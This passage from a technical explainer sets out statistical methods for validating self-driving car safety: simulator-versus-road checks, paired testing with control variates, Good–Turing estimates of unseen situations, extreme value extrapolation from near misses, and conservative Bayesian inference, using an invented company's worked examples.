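Let $\theta_s$ and $\theta_r$ be the true failure probabilities in simulation and on the road, and let $\hat\theta_s$ and $\hat\theta_r$ be the estimates from tests. Zhao and colleagues split the difference between the estimates into three parts:

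$$\hat\theta_s-\hat\theta_r=\underbrace{(\hat\theta_s-\theta_s)}_{\text{sampling error in simulation}}+\underbrace{(\theta_s-\theta_r)}_{\text{simulator bias}}+\underbrace{(\theta_r-\hat\theta_r)}_{\text{sampling error on the road}}$$

Running more simulations and road tests reduces the sampling error in each, but the simulator's bias stays the same until engineers change the simulator.

They propose accepting a simulator if the two estimates agree within a chosen tolerance, with a chosen confidence. In their illustration, a "failure" is a near miss, the tolerance is 0.02 and the confidence is 95%. The car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated ones (2.25%). The difference is 0.0115, with a standard error of

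$$\sqrt{\frac{0.034\times0.966}{500}+\frac{0.0225\times0.9775}{2000}}\approx 0.0088 .$$

If the difference follows a normal distribution centred on 0.0115, it lies within 0.02 with probability 0.83, so the simulator fails the check.

Simulating another 2,000 scenarios brings the total to 102 near misses in 4,000 and raises the probability to 0.91. Most of this gain occurs because the second 2,000 scenarios happened to contain 57 near misses, compared with 45 in the first 2,000. If the simulated rate had stayed at 2.25%, doubling the runs would have raised the probability only to 0.84, and unlimited simulation only to 0.85, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small road sample.

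The engineers in the example then improve the simulator. The new version produces 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios and only just passes, with a probability of 0.951. If it had failed again, they would have looked for the smallest tolerance it could meet, which for the original simulator is about 0.026. After the new version passes, they run 50,000 scenarios on it and count 1,415 near misses, a rate of 2.83% (95% confidence interval 2.69% to 2.98%). After release, they keep comparing the simulator with new road data and repeat the check if the two no longer agree.

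That final interval covers only the near-miss rate in simulation. The check allowed the road rate to differ by up to two percentage points, so the road rate could still be anywhere from about 0.7% to 5%. Engineers can also adjust a simulator until it reproduces the chance features of one set of 500 road scenarios, so they should keep a separate set of road tests for the final check.

### How a bad simulator can pass

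In this illustration, near misses are common, but the company permits only one serious collision in 10,000 encounters with the pedestrian. A car that fails exactly that often has a 95% chance of completing 500 encounters without a failure, and a simulator in which the car never fails would match that result perfectly. Zhao and colleagues warn that when failures are this rare, small road samples will generally contain none, and the check may then approve a simulator that also misses them.

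A fixed tolerance makes this worse. Suppose the real car hits 5 of 500 pedestrians and the simulated car hits none of 2,000. The same calculation gives a 99% probability that the rates agree within 0.02. The simulator passes, although the real car hits pedestrians a hundred times as often as the company permits. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that relative error often matters more than absolute error in real safety cases, and that their normal approximation breaks down for rare failures. But using a relative tolerance would require many more road tests. Estimating a probability of 1 in 10,000 to within about a third takes roughly 100,000 real encounters, more than three times as many as the failure-free road test, which needs no simulator.

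Failing the check is therefore useful evidence that either the simulator is inaccurate or the road sample is unrepresentative, but passing is weak evidence that the simulator is accurate. Zhao and colleagues propose adding evidence about how good the physical models are and how well the simulator was developed, but they leave the Bayesian argument for combining all the evidence to later work. They also suggest treating the two kinds of error differently, because a simulated failure that never happens on the road may be tolerable, whereas a real hazard that the simulator misses could be catastrophic.

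### What has to match

Because serious collisions are too rare to compare directly, the company has to compare things it can observe in every encounter.

For simulated sensor data, the important test is whether the perception system responds as it would to real data, since a neural network can react differently to two images that look alike to a person. The company could measure the distance at which the perception system first reports the pedestrian in real and simulated versions of the same encounter.

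A small error in the simulated vehicle dynamics matters most when the car can barely stop in time. Suppose the simulator leaves out a brake delay of 0.1 seconds. At 10 m/s on a dry road, the simulated car stops just in time for a pedestrian 13.3 metres ahead. The real car travels another metre before it brakes and hits the person at about 3.5 m/s (8 mph). If the pedestrian is 30 metres ahead, both cars stop in time despite the error.

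Simulated road users also have to react realistically. A real pedestrian who notices the car may freeze or jump back. The simulator may produce too many collisions if its pedestrians always keep walking, and it will produce too few if they always jump clear.

Researchers have studied these parts unevenly. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies that tried to measure or reduce the difference between simulated and real tests. Of these, 84 dealt only with perception and 15 only with the behaviour of other road users. Just 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions. The review covers only peer-reviewed work, so car makers may have better comparisons that they haven't published.

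### Similar totals, different failures

A simulator may produce different failures from the road even when the failure rates match. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) drove a small model car around indoor tracks with stationary obstacles and repeated the runs in a simulator. They tested an end-to-end network that steers from camera images and a modular system that finds obstacles by lidar.

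They also tried two intermediate methods. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, the real car moves but its driving system receives simulated sensor data. In mixed reality, the system receives real sensor data with virtual objects added. The table shows how many runs ended with the car hitting an obstacle or leaving its lane.

| Driving system and scenario | Real | Simulated | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
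|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy obstacles | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, hard obstacles | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar, easy obstacles | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar, hard obstacles | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Lidar, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

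No system failed in the same scenario both in reality and in simulation, although the overall failure counts were fairly close, at 7 of 29 real runs and 5 of 29 simulated runs. An engineer relying on the simulator would have tried to fix how the camera system handled hard obstacles, where the real car had no trouble, and would have missed all seven real failures.

To find the cause of the lidar system's failures, the researchers gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles. All eight real runs then succeeded, and the distance between the real and simulated paths fell from 1.37 metres to 0.25 metres, which suggests that perception caused the failures. Given the same commands as the real car, the simulated car also travelled 30% too far in a straight line, and its left turns were 45% too tight, compared with 14% for right turns. The researchers suspect that the simulated car had been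 calibrated on right turns. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing removed the steering error but increased the braking-distance error to 5 cm, when the real car stopped in 18 cm.

The camera system failed five times in simulation and never in the real tests, which is the only difference clearly too large to be chance with so few runs. The tests also used a slow model car among stationary obstacles, so we can't infer from them how large the differences would be for a full-size car. But this one example shows that the failures can be completely different even when the totals are similar.

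### Replays, tracks and generated worlds

Log replay feeds recorded sensor data to a new version of the software. It works well for checking whether perception detects a recorded pedestrian, but the recording stays the same whatever the new software does. If the new software brakes earlier, the next image still shows the view from where the old software drove the car.

Reactive simulation lets the car and other road users respond to each other, which can change the result considerably. In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used nuPlan, a public driving dataset, to measure how often the car came within a second of a collision at intersections, both when other vehicles followed fixed paths and when they reacted. The correlation between the two sets of results was only about 0.43. Reactive simulation may still be no closer to real driving, because its model of how people react can also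 be wrong.

On a test track, engineers can repeat a simulated encounter with the real car, brakes and sensors. This is the most direct check of stopping distance and detection. However, a dummy pedestrian doesn't react to the car as a person would, and an empty track doesn't look like a street full of parked vans.

A newer method uses a neural network to generate the whole scene. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a system based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive three-dimensional environments. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can change the car's actions, the road layout and other road users' behaviour, and can use text prompts to change the time of day or weather. They can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says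 Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that Waymo announced the model on 6 February and expects it to help the company expand to more markets.

Waymo contrasts its model with methods that reconstruct a recorded scene in three dimensions. When the simulated car takes a route very different from the recorded one, those methods have no data for what the original cameras didn't see, and the images break down. Waymo's model fills in the missing parts. It can also generate situations that Waymo's cars have never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road.

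This could be very useful for finding failures, but it is harder to use for estimating how often they occur. A house or pedestrian that the model fills in may look plausible but differ from the real one. If no Waymo car has recorded a situation, the company also has no lidar data of its own to compare with the generated scan. Importance sampling would also need the probability of meeting an elephant, for example, which a written request for one doesn't provide.

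Waymo calls the simulations "hyper-realistic" but gives no measured comparison with the road. In a review independent of Waymo, Lambertenghi and colleagues say such a comparison should cover new viewpoints, the reactions of other road users, consistency over time, and agreement between the sensors. They warn that matching recorded data doesn't show that a learned simulator stays accurate once the car leaves the recorded path.

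Luo and colleagues, who work mainly at NVIDIA, tested a reconstruction simulator that the company built. They compared real drives with reconstructions of the same drives and found correlations above 0.9 for both the distance to the nearest vehicle and how well the car kept to the centre of its lane. These results are encouraging, but the test was favourable. The same software drove in both settings, so the simulated car presumably stayed close to the recorded route, and neither measure includes collisions.

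### Testing in pairs

Running the same encounters in both settings lets engineers estimate the simulator's bias and correct for it. Suppose the invented company stages 400 encounters on a track and reproduces each one in simulation. Near misses occur in 40 of the real encounters (10%) and 30 of the simulated ones (7.5%), so the simulator's rate is 2.5 percentage points too low. The company then simulates another 20,000 encounters and finds near misses in 8%. Adding the 2.5 points gives a corrected estimate of 10.5%.

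If 26 encounters were near misses in both settings, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 1.07 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the real tests alone. The company would need about 785 real encounters to get the same precision without the simulator.

This is an example of the method of control variates. Let $F_i$ be the real result of encounter $i$, $G_i$ its simulated result, and $G'_j$ the results of the $k$ extra simulations. With $n$ pairs, the estimate is

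$$\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(F_i-\beta G_i)+\frac{\beta}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}G'_j .$$

The example above uses $\beta=1$. The best value is

$$\beta=\frac{k}{k+n}\,\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(F,G)}{\operatorname{Var}(G)}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(F)}{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated results. Prediction-powered inference applies the same idea to a model's predicted labels, using a small set of human labels to correct a large set of predictions.

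This method relies on the simulated result rising and falling with the real one, so it can work even if the simulator is inaccurate. When the simulator always overestimates the stopping distance by exactly two metres, for example, we can measure the error from the pairs and correct for it. With unlimited simulation, a correlation of 0.5 between simulated and real results reduces the real tests needed by 25%, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces them by 81%.

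In Luo and colleagues' intersection data, the correlation between real and simulated distances to the nearest vehicle was 0.995. With 138 pairs of real and simulated drives and 781 extra simulations, their estimate was as precise as one from 807 real drives. Simulation helped much less in their tests of a four-legged robot, where the correlation for speed errors was only 0.07 and the variance fell by 0.3%. They then trained a network on 50 of the 200 robot pairs to predict the real result from the simulated result and the commanded speed. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but the variance still fell by only about 6%, partly because the estimate could no longer use those 50 pairs.

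The pairs, like any test sample, must resemble the driving that the estimate is about. Luo and colleagues assume that all tests come from the same distribution, but concede that companies often collect more data on dangerous or interesting situations.

Comparing two simulators is cheaper than comparing one with the road. *SimFusion* (2026) describes running the same scenarios in simpler and more detailed simulators. The smallest distance between the car and other road users agreed more closely between simulators when the car failed in both than when it passed in both. This supports using the simpler simulator to look for dangerous scenarios before running them in the detailed one. But two simulators can share a mistake, so their agreement can't replace a comparison with the road.

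### Pairs without failures

Paired testing helps little when no real failures occur. If none of the 400 staged encounters ends in a serious collision, every $F_i$ is zero, so the estimated covariance is zero. The best $\beta$ is then zero too, so the formula gives the simulator results no weight and estimates the failure probability as zero.

The company might instead keep the simulated probability and try to show that the simulator seldom misses a failure:

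$$P(\text{fails on the road})\le P(\text{fails in simulation})+P(\text{fails on the road but passes in simulation}).$$

After 400 pairs without a real failure, the last term, the probability of a real failure that the simulator misses, could still be as high as 0.75% at 95% confidence. That is 75 times the permitted total of 10 in 100,000. If a very large simulation has already put the probability of failing in simulation at 5 in 100,000, that leaves 5 in 100,000 for failures that the simulator misses. Confirming this takes about 60,000 pairs with no such failure, twice as many real encounters as testing the car without a simulator would take.

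The company can still use pairs to check quantities that vary in every encounter, such as the distance left between the car and the pedestrian. A few hundred pairs may give a good estimate of the simulator's average error in that distance. But serious collisions depend on extreme cases, and a simulator with the right average can still be wrong about the one person in 10,000 whom the car's perception system doesn't detect. Luo and colleagues limit their method to averages and leave extreme outcomes to future work.

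### Credibility checks

Regulators and safety assessors don't rely on a single measure of simulator accuracy. According to the review by Lambertenghi and colleagues, UN guidelines on testing automated vehicles recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones. A company that uses the simulator for scenarios outside that comparison has to justify doing so. This requirement is sensible, but its value depends largely on what an assessor accepts as a justification. A simulator that matches track tests for pedestrians who walk into the road 10 metres away may not be accurate for those who run out 5 metres away.

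Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, also combines checks of the simulation model with physical tests. Its virtual testing protocol allows idealised perception, so the simulated car can be given the correct positions of other road users. This may be adequate for a limited test of braking and steering, but it leaves out late or missed detection, which accounts for half of the failures the invented company permits.

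Lambertenghi and colleagues want researchers to publish paired simulated and real tests covering all four combinations of pass and fail, including cases close to the pass mark. An assessor could then see how often a simulator misses a real failure and how often it reports a false one. They also want companies to state when the simulator's remaining error could change a result, and to treat that result as unresolved. For example, if the simulated car stops half a metre from a pedestrian but the simulator's stopping distances can be wrong by a metre, the company should repeat the encounter on a track before counting it as a pass.

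Changing the car or the simulator can make some or all of the earlier comparisons out of date. If the invented company retrains its perception system, its comparisons of simulated and real braking may still hold, but it has to repeat the ones that measure when the car detects the pedestrian.

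## Estimating the risk from situations not yet seen

The company tests its car against the invented pedestrian behind the van because somebody thought of that situation. A situation nobody has thought of adds nothing to the calculated failure rate, however dangerous it is. In an ordinary car, the driver deals with such surprises. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) lists two unsolved tasks for cars without a driver: working out how much of the ODD a set of tested scenarios covers, and working out how much risk remains outside it.

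As Betschinske and colleagues explain, ISO 21448 requires a company to show that the remaining risk, from unknown hazardous scenarios, also meets its acceptance criterion. The standard recommends exploring real traffic and running long fleet tests to do so. The remaining risk is the chance $M$ that the next encounter is of an unseen kind, multiplied by the chance that the car fails in such an encounter.

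### Kinds seen exactly once

Irving John Good and Alan Turing found a way to estimate $M$ while trying to break the Enigma cipher, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022). If a log of $n$ encounters contains $N_1$ kinds that occur exactly once, then

$$\hat M=\frac{N_1}{n}.$$

This works because any encounter in the log, had it come last, would have been new only if its kind appeared nowhere else in the log. If the encounters come in random order, the share of encounters whose kind appears only once therefore estimates the chance that the latest encounter is of a new kind. The next encounter is in almost the same position, with just one more encounter before it. *Forking* (2026) shows that the expected value of $N_1/n$ in a log of $n$ encounters exactly equals the expected chance, after $n-1$ encounters, that the next is of a new kind.

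Suppose the invented company has logged 200,000 unusual encounters, and 40 kinds appear only once. The chance that the next unusual encounter is of a new kind is then about 40 in 200,000, or 1 in 5,000. If the cars have one unusual encounter every 100 miles, they meet a new kind about every 500,000 miles, or 200 times in 100 million miles. If the company allots unseen kinds a tenth of its target, as it did for the pedestrian, at most 1 in 200 encounters with a new kind can end in a serious collision.

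An older approach to situations not yet seen is the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many draws it takes to collect every kind of coupon. Florian Hauer and colleagues applied it to driving scenarios in 2019. If there are $m$ kinds and each makes up at least a share $p$ of encounters, the chance that at least one is still missing after $n$ encounters is at most about $m\,e^{-pn}$. For 100 kinds that each make up at least 1 in 10,000 encounters, about 76,000 encounters reduce that chance to 5%. Unlike the Good–Turing estimate, this calculation requires the company to know how many kinds exist and how rare the rarest one is, and it doesn't know either.

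### What counts as a new kind

The estimate depends heavily on how engineers sort the log, even when the car and the roads are the same. If they split every kind by weather and time of day, the number of kinds seen once might rise from 40 to 2,000, which would raise the estimated chance of a new kind from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 100. If they instead merge kinds into broader ones, such as "object on the road" for sofas, ladders and mattresses, the number seen once might fall to 2 and the estimate to 1 in 100,000. The estimate would be 0 if all encounters shared one category and 1 if each had its own.

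A sensible grouping puts two encounters together if the car is about equally likely to fail in both. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) suggests counting a failure as new if the fixes engineers have already made wouldn't have prevented it. The company should choose its rule before it counts, because if it chooses afterwards, it can get almost any answer by merging categories.

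Engineers also learn little about how the car handles a kind of situation from seeing it once. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies the idea to small sensing devices, therefore estimates the total probability of all states with too few observations, including those with none. Good and Turing's reasoning also covers kinds seen once. If 80 kinds appear exactly twice in the invented log, the kinds seen once have a total probability of about 2 × 80 in 200,000. Adding the 40 in 200,000 for unseen kinds gives a chance of about 200 in 200,000, or 1 in 1,000, that the next encounter belongs to a kind seen at most once.

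The log must also be close to a random sample. If a street parade produces 50 encounters with people on stilts in one evening, that kind of encounter counts as seen 50 times, although the fleet met only one parade. When most surprises come in bunches, few kinds appear exactly once and the estimate is too low. Counting each event once, however many encounters it produces, reduces this error. A worse problem is that what enters the log often depends on the car's perception software. If the software labels a person on stilts as a lamp post, the encounter looks routine and nobody examines it.

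### From novelty to harm

The Good–Turing estimate bounds how often the car meets a new kind of situation, but not how often those meetings cause harm. The log contains some evidence about harm, because every kind in it was once new. Suppose it contains 600 kinds and the car had no serious collision the first time it met each one. By the rule for failure-free tests, the 95% upper bound on the chance of failure in a first meeting is about 1 in 200, the rate the company permits. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the car probably met the more common kinds first, and those may be easier than the ones still missing. Earlier versions of the software also handled many of the first meetings.

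Li and colleagues instead estimate the chance that the next test produces a failure unlike any seen so far. Their method lets engineers check the result after every test and stop when it is low enough, which would invalidate an ordinary confidence bound. It works like a series of bets. To show that the chance of a new kind of failure is below $u$, the engineers start with a capital of 1 and after each test multiply it by

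$$1+\lambda(u-z),$$

where $z$ is 1 if the test produced a new kind of failure and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bet. As long as the true chance is $u$ or more, the bets don't gain on average, so the capital has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. When it does reach 20, the engineers can stop with 95% confidence.

With $u$ at 1 in 5,000 and $\lambda=1$, this takes about 15,000 tests without a new failure, the same as an ordinary failure-free test. But a single new failure would wipe out nearly all the capital. With $\lambda=0.5$, it takes 30,000 tests without a new failure, but each new failure only halves the capital, which adds about 7,000 tests. Li and colleagues average over many bet sizes and starting points, so that a burst of new failures early in testing does little damage.

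In a test on 5,001 recorded sessions of AI coding agents, with failures sorted into 538 categories, it took 3,045 sessions on average to get the chance of a new kind of failure below 10%. This supports the mathematics, but about a fifth of the sessions were candidates for failure, and a car has far fewer failures to learn from. If the invented company has seen no serious collision, the method gives no better bound than counting failure-free encounters. It is more useful for milder failures, such as hard braking for no reason.

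### Many rare kinds

Two fleets can have the same chance of a surprise, but further driving may lower it much more for one than for the other. If the chance is 1 in 5,000 per unusual encounter for both, the first fleet's might come from ten unseen kinds of situation, each with a probability of 1 in 50,000. Over another 200,000 unusual encounters, that fleet would meet each kind four times on average, and its chance of a surprise would fall to about 1 in 270,000. The second fleet's might come from a million unseen kinds, each with a probability of 1 in 5 billion. In another 200,000 unusual encounters, that fleet would meet about 40 of them, and its chance of a surprise would be practically unchanged.

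Koopman warns about the second case, in which many situations, each too rare to matter alone, may together make up most of the risk. Fixing each one as it appears would then barely reduce the risk, so the car needs a safe general response to things it doesn't recognise, such as slowing down.

The number of kinds of situation seen twice can help tell the two cases apart. A log with 40 kinds seen once should contain about 80 seen twice if the unseen kinds resemble the first fleet's, and almost none if they resemble the second fleet's. Real logs will probably fall somewhere in between, but a company that keeps finding new kinds and seldom sees one again shouldn't expect more driving to complete its list.

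### From near misses to collisions

Extreme value theory does not need the list. Engineers first used it to work out, from a short record, what forces a structure must withstand over a much longer life. A common example is choosing the height of a sea wall. For a car, the record consists of near misses, and the rare event is a collision.

Engineers need a threat measure, a number that rises as the car gets closer to a collision and has a known value at which the collision happens or becomes unavoidable. They choose a threshold $u$ and keep only the peaks above it. For a high enough threshold, the amount $y$ by which a peak exceeds it approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

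$$P(X>u+y\mid X>u)=\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The scale $\sigma$ determines how far typical peaks go beyond the threshold, and the shape $\xi$ determines how quickly the tail thins out. At $\xi=0$ the formula becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$. A positive shape gives a heavier tail. With a negative shape, no peak can exceed the threshold by more than $\sigma/|\xi|$.

Small differences in shape matter a lot far from the data. In the table's invented example, one pedestrian encounter in five passes the threshold, and a collision lies ten scale units beyond it.

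| Shape | Chance that a peak above the threshold reaches a collision | Collisions per encounter |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 1 in a million | 2 in 10 million |
| 0 | 4.5 in 100,000 | 9 in a million |
| 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 10,000 |

The company permits 1 in 10,000, so the car passes easily with the first two shapes and fails with the third. With 400 independent near misses, the usual standard error of the shape is about 0.05. If the estimated shape were zero, its 95% interval would therefore run from about −0.1 to 0.1. At −0.1 the tail would end exactly at the collision, which implies no collisions, while a shape of 0.1 implies twice the permitted number.

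### A test on 250,000 kilometres

*TRUST-ME* (Nilsson, Åsljung and Fredriksson, 2018) reports on a Swedish project that tested the method on about 250,000 km of driving, mostly in Germany and Sweden. Human test drivers were at the wheel, which allowed a comparison with crash statistics. The German statistics imply that a driver causes a rear-end collision about once every 3.85 million km, so the data covered about a fifteenth of that distance.

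The researchers compared two threat measures. Time to collision is the number of seconds until impact if both vehicles continue as they are. The brake threat number is the braking needed to avoid the collision divided by the braking available, so at 1 the driver can no longer avoid it by braking. Different automatic methods of choosing the threshold gave these results:

| Threat measure | Threshold | Peaks used | Shape | Estimated distance between collisions |
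|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake threat number | 0.337 | 176 | −0.09 | Far longer than in crash statistics |
| Brake threat number | 0.190 | 3,477 | 0.13 | Shorter than in crash statistics |
| Brake threat number | 0.170 | 5,429 | 0.10 | 3 million km |
| Time to collision | 2.48 s | 1,104 | −0.19 | No collision ever |
| Time to collision | 2.43 s | 974 | −0.17 | No collision ever |

Time to collision failed because the same value can correspond to different levels of danger. A car two seconds from a stationary obstacle needs to brake at only 1.25 m/s² if it is travelling at 5 m/s, but at 25 m/s it needs 6.25 m/s², more than the invented car can manage on a dry road. Most of the 1,000 most extreme values came from slow traffic, where a short time to collision is often harmless. Nilsson and colleagues note that an earlier study predicted head-on collisions during overtaking well with this measure,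 because in that situation the time left does determine the danger.

The brake threat number did better, since the crash statistics lie within the 90% interval at all three thresholds. But the intervals are wide, running from 1.22 to 8.38 million km at the threshold of 0.170. The estimate closest to the crash statistics also fits the most dangerous peaks rather poorly. The estimate at the highest threshold fits those peaks better and implies that the drivers were much safer than average. They may have been, since they were trained and rested, but the crash statistics can't confirm it.

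At the highest threshold, the researchers could claim with 95% confidence that collisions were more than 3.74 million km apart on average. A failure-free test would need 11.2 million km to support the same claim, 45 times as much driving as the extreme value method used. This comparison assumes that the extreme value model of near misses is right, an assumption the failure-free test doesn't need.

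More recent work still uses both measures. *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis* (Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues, 2026) combines several criteria to choose the threshold and applies the brake threat number to field data from Volvo cars. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) fits a model to the shortest time to collision between pairs of vehicles recorded by Waymo's sensors, and includes vehicle dynamics such as speed and steering. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes a similar study of roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. That study estimates the crash risk on those roads rather than the failure rate of Waymo's software.

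### Collisions without a near miss

Extrapolation works only if collisions are more extreme versions of near misses. This is plausible for a driver who follows too closely, since the habit that causes a crash also causes many close calls. Nilsson and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption doesn't hold for a driver who has a heart attack. For a self-driving car, they expect the threat measure to reflect late detection but not the failure of a single control unit that has a backup.

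A pedestrian whom the car never detects is a clearer exception. The car doesn't brake or swerve, and if the person happens to get across in time, the system's log shows neither a pedestrian nor a near miss. Suppose the perception system misses 5 people in 100,000 encounters, the most it is allowed, and the car handles the rest well. A fit to the other 99,995 might give a collision probability of 1 in a million, while the missed pedestrians alone could cause up to 50 times as many collisions. More driving would make the fit more precise but wouldn't correct this underestimate.

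A proved planner makes the assumption harder to defend. It keeps every detected pedestrian within the braking limit, so the peaks bunch up below that limit and the fitted tail may end before a collision. The remaining collisions happen when the proof's assumptions fail, for example because of ice or a missed detection, and ordinary peaks provide little information about such failures. Peaks in the human data also bunched up, though less strongly, perhaps because drivers react more strongly when a situation becomes serious.

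The company can extrapolate from near misses with pedestrians the car detects and add a separate bound for those it fails to detect. That bound needs data from a source that doesn't share the car's blind spots, such as roadside cameras. Åsljung (2022), in *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles*, also says that finding missed objects would require a dependable reference sensor. He adds that the exact values of the threat measure matter more when extrapolating from near misses than in subset simulation, where the measure mainly has to rank runs correctly.

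Betschinske and colleagues reviewed many proposals for reducing road testing and found that each had gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and that none could fully replace driving on real roads.

### New cities, roadworks and seasons

Both methods estimate risk only for the roads where the company collected its data. In the earlier table of invented numbers, very rare encounters caused 10 of the 12 failures per 100 million. If such encounters rise from 0.01% to 0.02% of all encounters in a new city, the total rises to 22 failures, although the mix of encounters has hardly changed.

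If the car's failure probability within each kind of encounter stays the same and no kind becomes more than $B$ times as common, the overall failure probability rises by at most a factor of $B$. This gives a company a simple way to allow for errors in its estimated frequencies. The bound doesn't cover kinds of encounter that never occurred in the old city, such as those with trams.

Li and colleagues extend their method to known shifts in the mix of tasks. They weight each test by how much more common its kind of task will be after release than during testing. The company has to know these ratios and cap them. With a cap of 10, the bets must be ten times smaller, so the shortest possible test for a limit of 1 in 5,000 grows from 15,000 to 150,000 encounters.

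A small trial can reveal an unknown shift. Suppose that 5 of the first 1,000 unusual encounters in the new city are of kinds not on the company's list. At the old rate of 1 in 5,000, the company would expect 0.2 such encounters. The new rate is about 1 in 200, so the cars meet something new every 20,000 miles instead of every 500,000. The old estimate is useless in that city until the company adds enough of the new kinds to its list.

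Roadworks can change a familiar route overnight, and a log that runs from April to October includes no driving in snow. Seasons also affect extreme value estimates. One version of the method uses the highest value from each block of time, and Åsljung points out that the conditions must be the same in every block. Data from a summer month and a winter month shouldn't be fitted together unless the model allows for the difference.

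ISO 21448 requires companies to keep monitoring the risk after release and to check whether their original estimate was accurate. Åsljung proposes monitoring near misses, so that a company can withdraw an unsafe version before many collisions occur. In his simulated trial of other vehicles cutting in ahead of the car, monitoring near misses led to unsafe software being stopped much sooner than counting collisions did.

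## Combining proofs and tests into one claim

The invented company now has a proof about its planner, recordings that test its perception system, many simulated encounters and a limited number of staged ones. It still needs 30,000 encounters without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the car has a serious collision in at most 1 in 10,000 encounters, because that calculation doesn't use anything the company knew before the test. But engineers who have proved a planner safe and seen it pass a million simulated encounters have some reason to expect no failures. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) lets an assessor take such reasons into account while making worst-case assumptions about anything they don't settle.

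### The least favourable prior

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the assessor believes about the failure rate before the test, and updates it with the results. Statisticians often choose a prior with a convenient shape. This does little harm if the test produces plenty of failures, but if it produces none, the estimate depends heavily on that shape.

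Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask the assessor for much less. The assessor only has to state a probability $\theta$ that the failure rate $X$ meets a strict engineering goal $\varepsilon$:

$$P(X\le\varepsilon)=\theta .$$

Infinitely many priors are consistent with this statement. CBI uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the company's claim that $X$ is no higher than some looser limit $p$.

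For a failure-free test, we can find this prior by asking where to put the probability. A car with failure rate $x$ passes $n$ trials with probability $(1-x)^n$, so worse cars are less likely to pass. The share $\theta$ has to lie at or below $\varepsilon$, and a clean test supports it least if it all lies exactly at $\varepsilon$. The remaining $1-\theta$ does the most damage just above $p$, because such a car misses the target but is more likely to pass than any car that misses it by more. The worst prior therefore has only two points, and Bayes' theorem gives

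$$P(X\le p\mid n\text{ trials, no failure})\;\ge\;\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^n\,\theta}{(1-\varepsilon)^n\,\theta+(1-p)^n(1-\theta)} .$$

Setting this to 95% and solving for $n$ gives

$$n\approx\frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{19\,(1-\theta)}{\theta} .$$

Zhao and colleagues applied this to RAND's problem of matching the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, with a goal 100 times stricter. An assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the car meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death, compared with RAND's 275 million. One who is only 10% sure needs 476 million. The table adds two more values of $\theta$ and applies the formula to the pedestrian example, with an invented goal of 1 failure in 100,000 encounters.

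| Confidence in the goal before the test (θ) | Miles without a death, RAND problem | Failure-free encounters, pedestrian example | Confidence after only 8,300 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0 | 0 | 98% |
| 90% | 69 million | 8,300 | 95% |
| 50% | 273 million | 32,700 | 68% |
| 10% | 476 million | 57,100 | 19% |

The saving comes from the assessor's prior confidence. In the first row, an assessor who is 95% sure that the car meets the strict goal is at least 95% sure that it meets the looser limit, so no test is needed. At 90%, the 8,300 encounters only have to raise the assessor's confidence from 90% to 95%. In the pedestrian example, the prior shortens the test only if $\theta$ is above about 56%.

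RAND's 95% also limits how often a bad car passes, which the Bayesian 95% does not. A car that fails in exactly 1 in 10,000 encounters has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 without a failure, but a 44% chance of completing 8,300. A claim based on the shorter test therefore depends far more on the assessor's prior belief being right.

Making the goal stricter only slightly reduces the testing needed. Even if $\varepsilon$ were zero, an assessor with 90% confidence would need about 7,500 encounters. Loosening the goal can require many more, because $n$ grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ approaches $p$. No amount of testing can support a claim stricter than the goal.

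The worst prior also depends on the question. Suppose the company has completed only 1,000 encounters and wants to know the average failure probability it should expect, not how confident it can be in a limit. With $\theta$ at 90%, the two-point prior above gives 1.8 in 100,000. A prior that puts the doubtful 10% at around 1 in 1,000 fits the assessor's statement equally well but gives 4.9 in 100,000. Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing the worst-case prior from another question always errs towards optimism.

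### What could justify the prior confidence

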